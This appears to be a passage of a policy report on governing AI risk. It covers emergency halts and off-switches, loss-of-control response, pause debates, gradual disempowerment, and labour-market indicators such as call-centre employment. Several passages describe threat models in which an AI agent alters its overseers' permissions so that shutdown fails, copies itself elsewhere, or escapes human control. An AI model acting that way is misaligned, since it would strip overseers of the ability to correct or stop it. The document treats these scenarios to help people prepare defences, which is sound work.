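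The means of stopping a model also have to be out of its reach. If an agent can change the permissions of the people overseeing it, a shutdown command may not work, so a data centre needs staff who can cut the power by hand. The operator also has to cancel any passwords and access keys the agent has been given, or a copy running elsewhere could go on using them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting advanced AI, proposed that countries build an "Off Switch". They mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to restrict dangerous AI worldwide. Governments could build most of it before agreeing on when to use it.

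*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, covers what to do if a halt comes too late: detecting that a system has escaped human control, escalating the alarm to people who can act, and containing the damage. It recommends that governments and developers agree on how to escalate an alarm and practise doing so. The slow handling of OpenAI's Medicare warning in Canberra shows why escalation needs work.

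There are fewer ways to stop an AI system once it has spread across the world's computers. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI to hunt the rogue system. It found that these methods might not work, and that the first two would do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect. The last useful moment to act may therefore come when a system first copies itself elsewhere, well before anyone is hurt. In the formula, *D* should be the level at which a model could escape, which is lower than the level at which it could do catastrophic damage.

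Some forecasters want more than an emergency halt. Lifland and colleagues call for developers to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants to pause progress on algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue. A pause like this needs much broader consent than an emergency halt, because it lasts until somebody judges that the conditions have been met, rather than until people have examined the alarm. On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified about the AI Futures Project's concerns to the US Senate's subcommittee on disaster management.

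### Decisions that a halt would only postpone

In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that preparing for an intelligence explosion requires much more than keeping AI under control. They consider what would happen if AI fitted a century of technological progress into a decade. At ten times the normal pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours, but decision-makers would think no faster.

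They expect several challenges to arrive close together. Besides settling the rights of digital beings, societies might face cheap new weapons, a small group using AI to take control of a country, and a race between countries to claim resources in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many of these problems can be left to superintelligent AI, which should be better at them than people are. But they think some decisions will come before AI is capable or trustworthy enough to help. A group that seized power early could also prevent anyone else from using AI to reverse this. They therefore recommend making it harder to concentrate power, working out law for space and digital beings in advance, and starting early to use AI tools that improve decisions, including in government.

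Most of these measures are hard to tie to a trigger, since work such as writing a constitution for digital beings can't be done in the three months after a capability test. But several are close to no-regret, because officials who know how to use AI well and limits on the power of any one office would be worth having even if AI progress stalled next year. The list's weakness is its breadth, since a government with a small staff would have to choose among the measures. The limits on seizing power seem the most urgent because a failure there could prevent any later correction.

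### What companies and governments have rehearsed

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reported in October 2026 that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories were privately preparing for a serious accident by working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. According to the same report, many people in the industry expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

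Private rehearsals can improve an AI company's own response, but they don't prepare the power companies and water utilities left out of them, which would have to disconnect equipment or switch to manual control. Outsiders also can't tell whether the exercises included a real test, such as timing how long staff take to stop a training run, or only a discussion.

Some government exercises have included companies. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to work through a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025. These exercises dealt mainly with cybersecurity, so participants practised using the channels they would need in a loss of control, but not deciding to halt a developer's most valuable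 project.

RAND has run games closer to that case. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), players took the roles of senior American security officials facing cyberattacks by AI agents. Their choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If officials wrongly believe a foreign government sent the agents, they may prepare to retaliate when they should be asking that government for help shutting the agents down.

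A developer, a cloud company, a grid operator and officials from at least two countries could test this in a joint exercise. It could begin with ambiguous evidence on a Friday evening and measure how long the group takes to identify who has the authority to order a halt, reach that person and confirm that the machines have stopped. The result would give a measured value for *r*, which is now a guess.

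### Abuse, false alarms and rivals

Emergency powers are easy to misuse. A government that can stop any training run could use that power to punish a company that had criticised it or to hold back one developer to help another. Misuse is a greater danger with AI than with tsunamis because sea gauge readings are public and hard to dispute, while much of the evidence about AI is confidential.

The power can be limited. It could allow officials to stop a system but not take it over or use it, and it could lapse within days unless a court or legislature renewed it. Independent reviewers could see the unredacted evidence and report publicly whether the trigger had been met. These limits reduce the risk of abuse, but they suit a short halt better than a long pause. If a danger took six months to fix, the power would have to be renewed repeatedly, with a political fight each time. A government determined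 to abuse the power might also ignore the limits.

Critics also worry about the cost of halting for a false alarm. The cost-loss rule used for drought can account for this cost if it is adjusted for the chance that a halt fails. Halting is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is above *C*/(*eL*), where *C* is the cost of the halt, *L* is the loss and *e* is the chance that the halt prevents the loss. For example, if a two-week halt costs $500 million and has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss, it is worth ordering when the danger is more than 1% likely. An industry-wide pause that costs $200 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing the same loss is worthwhile only when the danger is more than 40% likely.

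These sums are invented, and the result depends largely on the choice of *L*. If *L* is human extinction, treated as an unlimited loss, the rule justifies any pause at any probability, so it can't help in choosing between pauses. The calculation is more useful for short halts, where even a moderate loss justifies the cost. OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests that a company can withstand a halt of that length. Repeated false alarms might still make people less willing to stop, especially at monthly doubling, when nearly half the alarms would be false.

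The hardest problem with halting development is that rivals may continue, which is why Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to halt. How much this matters depends on the length of the halt. A developer six months ahead can stop for two weeks and still be well ahead, though few companies know their lead that precisely. A rule that stopped every large developer in a country at the same time would remove the problem of domestic rivals.

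A pause by American companies would not stop foreign rivals. Lifland and colleagues reply that racing may not protect an American lead either, because China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher and perhaps the model itself. This weakens the case for rushing, but it also means that a rival who had already stolen the recipe could carry on while American companies paused. Security therefore has to improve before a long pause, or at the latest alongside it. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need China's consent to a treaty.

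Any such treaty would need a way to check that the other side had stopped. Inspectors could look for the largest training runs by tracking the chips and electricity they use. Small experiments on better algorithms are much harder to detect, and they would produce most of the progress in a software-only singularity. Two governments could therefore verify that both had halted their largest runs and still be unable to rule out a takeoff in a laboratory whose power use had not risen.

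## Preparing for slow, accumulating AI harm

An emergency halt is little use against AI systems that do exactly what their buyers want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their own societies to such systems, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any plot by AI to take over. Companies, governments and consumers would each replace people with AI for sensible reasons. By the time the result was plainly bad, people might no longer be able to reverse it.

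### How people could lose influence step by step

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that none of the three can run without people. Nobody has ever seen a state without human officials or an economy without workers, so it is easy to overlook how much protection this gives.

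Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work, most income will no longer go to workers. Firms have strong reasons to switch to AI, because it can work around the clock, is cheap to copy, and involves no minimum wage or payroll tax. Expectations speed this up. A student who thinks AI will do most translation won't train as a translator, and the resulting shortage of translators gives firms another reason to use AI.

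People might still get richer for a while through shares or government payments, even as they make fewer of the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

Culture has had a safeguard against harmful ideas, because ideas needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea can spread without a thriving human community. AI could also try out new versions of an idea faster than people learn to resist them.

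Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. AI could reduce that dependence much further, because human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and an automated force might not.

Government efforts to repair a failing economy can move the problem to the state. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also use economic power to shape law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

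The smaller harms that Kasirzadeh describes could reinforce each other in a similar way. A local failure spreads to connected sectors, and reactions to the failure make it worse. For example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. A warning system would most need to detect when a society is close to collapse, but Kasirzadeh does not explain how anyone would recognise this.

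### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts are "insufficiently sociologically specified" because they describe feedback that makes things worse, leave out feedback that would slow AI down, and treat the public as onlookers. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their contracts in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. A loss of influence in the United States also need not happen in the European Union, where workers have stronger protections.

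Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of superhuman AI changes what governments and developers do, which may happen before such AI exists. Just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank, a widely believed forecast of disempowerment could provoke enough opposition to prevent that outcome.

The critique successfully challenges the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but its charge that the scenarios lack a mechanism is less convincing. Kulveit and colleagues explain in some detail why competition would push people out and why governments would then have less reason to listen to them, but not how strongly people would resist along the way. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and argues that they become harder as the damage builds up.

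The historical examples also support the opposing view. The machine-breakers did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so a public that waited until AI could do most jobs would have lost its most effective means of resistance.

A made-up example shows what the dispute turns on. Score people's influence over their institutions from 0 to 100. Suppose AI adoption removes 2 points a year, while elections, courts and protest restore 4% of whatever influence remains:

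yearly change = 0.04 × influence − 2

At 60 points, people win back 2.4 points a year and lose 2, so their influence recovers. At 40 points, they win back only 1.6, so their influence declines, and faster each year. The tipping point is 50 (2 / 0.04). A strong political movement that doubled the recovery rate from 4% to 8% would lower it to 25. Jedlička in effect expects a high recovery rate, while Kulveit and colleagues stress that recovery depends on the influence people still have. Nobody has measured the rate of loss or the rate of recovery, and Jedlička admits to offering no systematic way to predict when resistance would win. But if influence behaves at all like this, early opposition is far more effective than late opposition.

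### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have decades to adapt to AI. They compare it to electricity and the internet. A new AI method has no effect on the economy until somebody turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained much from it only once their owners had redesigned the whole building and the jobs in it.

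Safety failures slow adoption further. An AI tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor suspects an infection. Hospitals that have experienced such a failure are slower to trust the next tool.

Some of the essay's evidence is now old. It cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey from this year in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. That shows how widely AI has spread, but it counts a company that uses AI for one monthly report the same as one that has handed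 over its customer service to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having a technology and relying on it still holds.

*AI as Normal Technology* mainly recommends resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and correct harm that nobody predicted. The later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Many such measures are close to no-regret, since a hospital that can run for a day without its software is better off whatever happens to AI. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, recommend promoting the spread of AI as well. The two aims can conflict, because the faster organisations come to rely on AI, the less time they have to build backups.

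The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which requires no sudden jump. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

The main disagreement is about what people do after AI takes over their tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to move to work that AI can't yet do, as workers did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the new work too. Data on where displaced workers go could help settle the question.

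### Call-centre jobs as an indicator

Call centres should be among the first places to show an effect of AI on employment, because chatbots can already do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

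But the Philippine industry association reported that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing about 3.7% to 1.68 million. Both findings can be right. If rich countries lost 150,000 jobs and the Philippines gained 60,000, the world total would fall by 90,000. AI may even have helped move the work. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when AI lowers the language barrier. The Philippine category also covers more than call centres.

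Neither total separates the effect of AI from other causes. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan notes that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation. He also points to American proposals to move call centres back to the United States, which could reduce hiring in Manila even if chatbots stopped improving.

Revelio Labs' figures on former call-centre workers are more informative. In the middle-income countries it studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is some evidence against the hope that workers will move into better-paid jobs as machines take over the simple tasks, though people also left call centres for poorly paid office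 jobs before chatbots were introduced.

Employment totals are also slow to change. A firm that wants fewer staff can stop replacing those who leave, so hiring falls first, especially of young people. The Straits Times describes a Stanford study of American payrolls in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers, largely because of weaker hiring. In South Korea, the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, while employment of people in their fifties rose in those industries. The Bank of Korea, which produced the figures, could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

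American figures have the same problem. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend implies, a gap of 4.5% from the expected total of about 33.4 million. The gap disappears if growth since 2019 would have been two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower even without AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. The pattern in job advertisements is harder to dismiss. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the wider economy.

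In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and changes in American employment. A review by the International Labour Organization found that large-scale displacement was still limited. Call-centre employment is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. It would be more useful if statistics offices broke the figures down by age and country and tracked the people who left these jobs.

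Wages could be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before automation is complete. In that scenario, a government watching only wages would see them rise until shortly before the collapse.

### What a phased scale would need

An AI equivalent of the IPC's five-phase hunger scale would need indicators that change early, agreed phases, a neutral body to assign them, and an action tied to each phase.

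People with jobs may still lose influence, so employment can't be the only indicator. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still make themselves, how complex legislation has become, and how far courts and security forces rely on AI.

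Dependence on AI is easier to measure than hunger in one respect, because researchers can test it by taking the AI away. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave out answers did better during practice. But in the exam, which they took without the tutor, they scored about 17% lower than students who had never used AI. Hospitals and tax offices could have staff work without AI for a day to detect any loss of skill before an outage.

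The scale below is an illustration for a single occupation or public service.

| Phase | Evidence | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stable | AI use grows, but hiring keeps pace with similar work | Publish figures every quarter |
| 2. Early strain | Hiring of young people lags for a year | Pay for apprenticeships; test work without AI |
| 3. Displacement | Employment falls for a year, and few leavers find better-paid work | Income support and training tied to real vacancies |
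| 4. Dependence | Staff can no longer do or check the work without AI | Restore human skills and backups before automating further |
| 5. Loss of correction | Courts or ministers order a change and nobody can carry it out | Suspend the system and use emergency staffing |

On this scale, call-centre work would be in phase 3 in countries where employment has fallen for a year and few of the workers who leave find better-paid jobs. The Philippines would be in phase 1 or 2, depending on how many young people firms are hiring, which can't be seen from the industry total. Like a famine declaration, phase 5 comes too late to prevent much harm, so most of the money should be available in phases 2 and 3.

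The boundaries between phases would be harder to defend than those of the IPC. Hunger analysts can check their scale against death rates, but human influence has no comparable unit, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is little outside reference to measure it against. Setting the boundaries would therefore be partly a political choice about how much dependence on AI a society will accept.

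National statistics offices would be natural classifiers if the law gave them access to AI companies' data on who uses their systems and for what. They should be independent of the companies and of ministries that promote AI. They should also have more than one source of funding, because famine reporting was disrupted when FEWS NET lost its US funding.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Sharing data is essential because each sector can look safe by itself. A few suppliers provide most of the chips, cloud services and models behind generative AI, according to a finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance, cited by the World Internet Conference. A bank regulator and a hospital regulator might each be satisfied that every institution they oversee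 has a backup supplier, without either noticing that all the backups are the same company.

### Four kinds of response

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a broader scheme in November 2026 that sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

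| | Limited or easy to correct | Widespread and lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Contain it quickly, as with fraud using cloned voices | Test before release and keep the means to shut down, as with AI that might escape control |
| **Less urgent** | Manage it routinely and review it from time to time, as with errors in a shop's chatbot | Monitor for years and adjust early, as with changes in jobs and education |

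The scheme is useful because it includes a separate response for slow harm, which most company frameworks lack. It also allows a risk to change category. For example, once a hospital relies on AI for every prescription, an error that was easy to correct can become urgent and widespread.

The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, however, so officials can always argue that a slow harm still needs only monitoring. They may also have less time than they think. If most jobs in an occupation will disappear in five years, and a training programme takes two years to set up and two to complete, the government has one year to decide. Monitoring therefore needs a deadline for a decision.

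Few governments are ready to use such a scheme. The same report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Even good incident reporting would miss most slow harm, because no one files an incident report when a graduate can't find a job. Large AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, contributed to the report, which is another reason for someone else to classify particular harms.

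### Who answers for slow harm

It is harder to hold anyone accountable for slow harm than for a sudden incident. After a break-in like the one at Medicare, a parliament can ask who knew and when. But when a profession shrinks over ten years, each employer has made a reasonable decision, each minister has served for only part of the time, and nobody has clearly failed. Elections are unlikely to solve this problem, since American voters gave presidents no detectable credit for preventing disasters.

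Governments could instead treat a change of phase as an event that requires a response. When the statistics office moved an occupation from phase 2 to phase 3, the labour minister would have, say, 60 days to carry out the agreed action or publish the reasons for not doing so. Britain has a similar rule for inflation: if it is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. The letter doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it records who made it and when. In 2011, aid agencies often had no record that anyone had decided to wait.

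AI companies would be responsible for accurate data, the statistics office for the classification, and the relevant minister for the response. Harms that cross several fields need someone with authority over all those fields, probably the head of government, because a labour minister can't order a bank to find another supplier. Some of the money for the response should flow automatically, as Kenya's drought payments are meant to, so that a reluctant minister can delay less of it.

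Making ministers responsible also gives them more power, and Kulveit and colleagues see this as the difficulty with relying on the state. A government that decides each year who receives an AI income could favour its supporters. Giving citizens a legal right to the payments, which they could enforce in court, would reduce that danger as long as human judges can still understand the rules and the evidence.

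National accountability is also limited when work can move between countries. If American lawmakers forced companies to bring call centres home, American employment figures might improve while employment in the Philippines fell. Philippine ministers would then have to explain to their voters a loss caused by American lawmakers, over whom those voters have no say.
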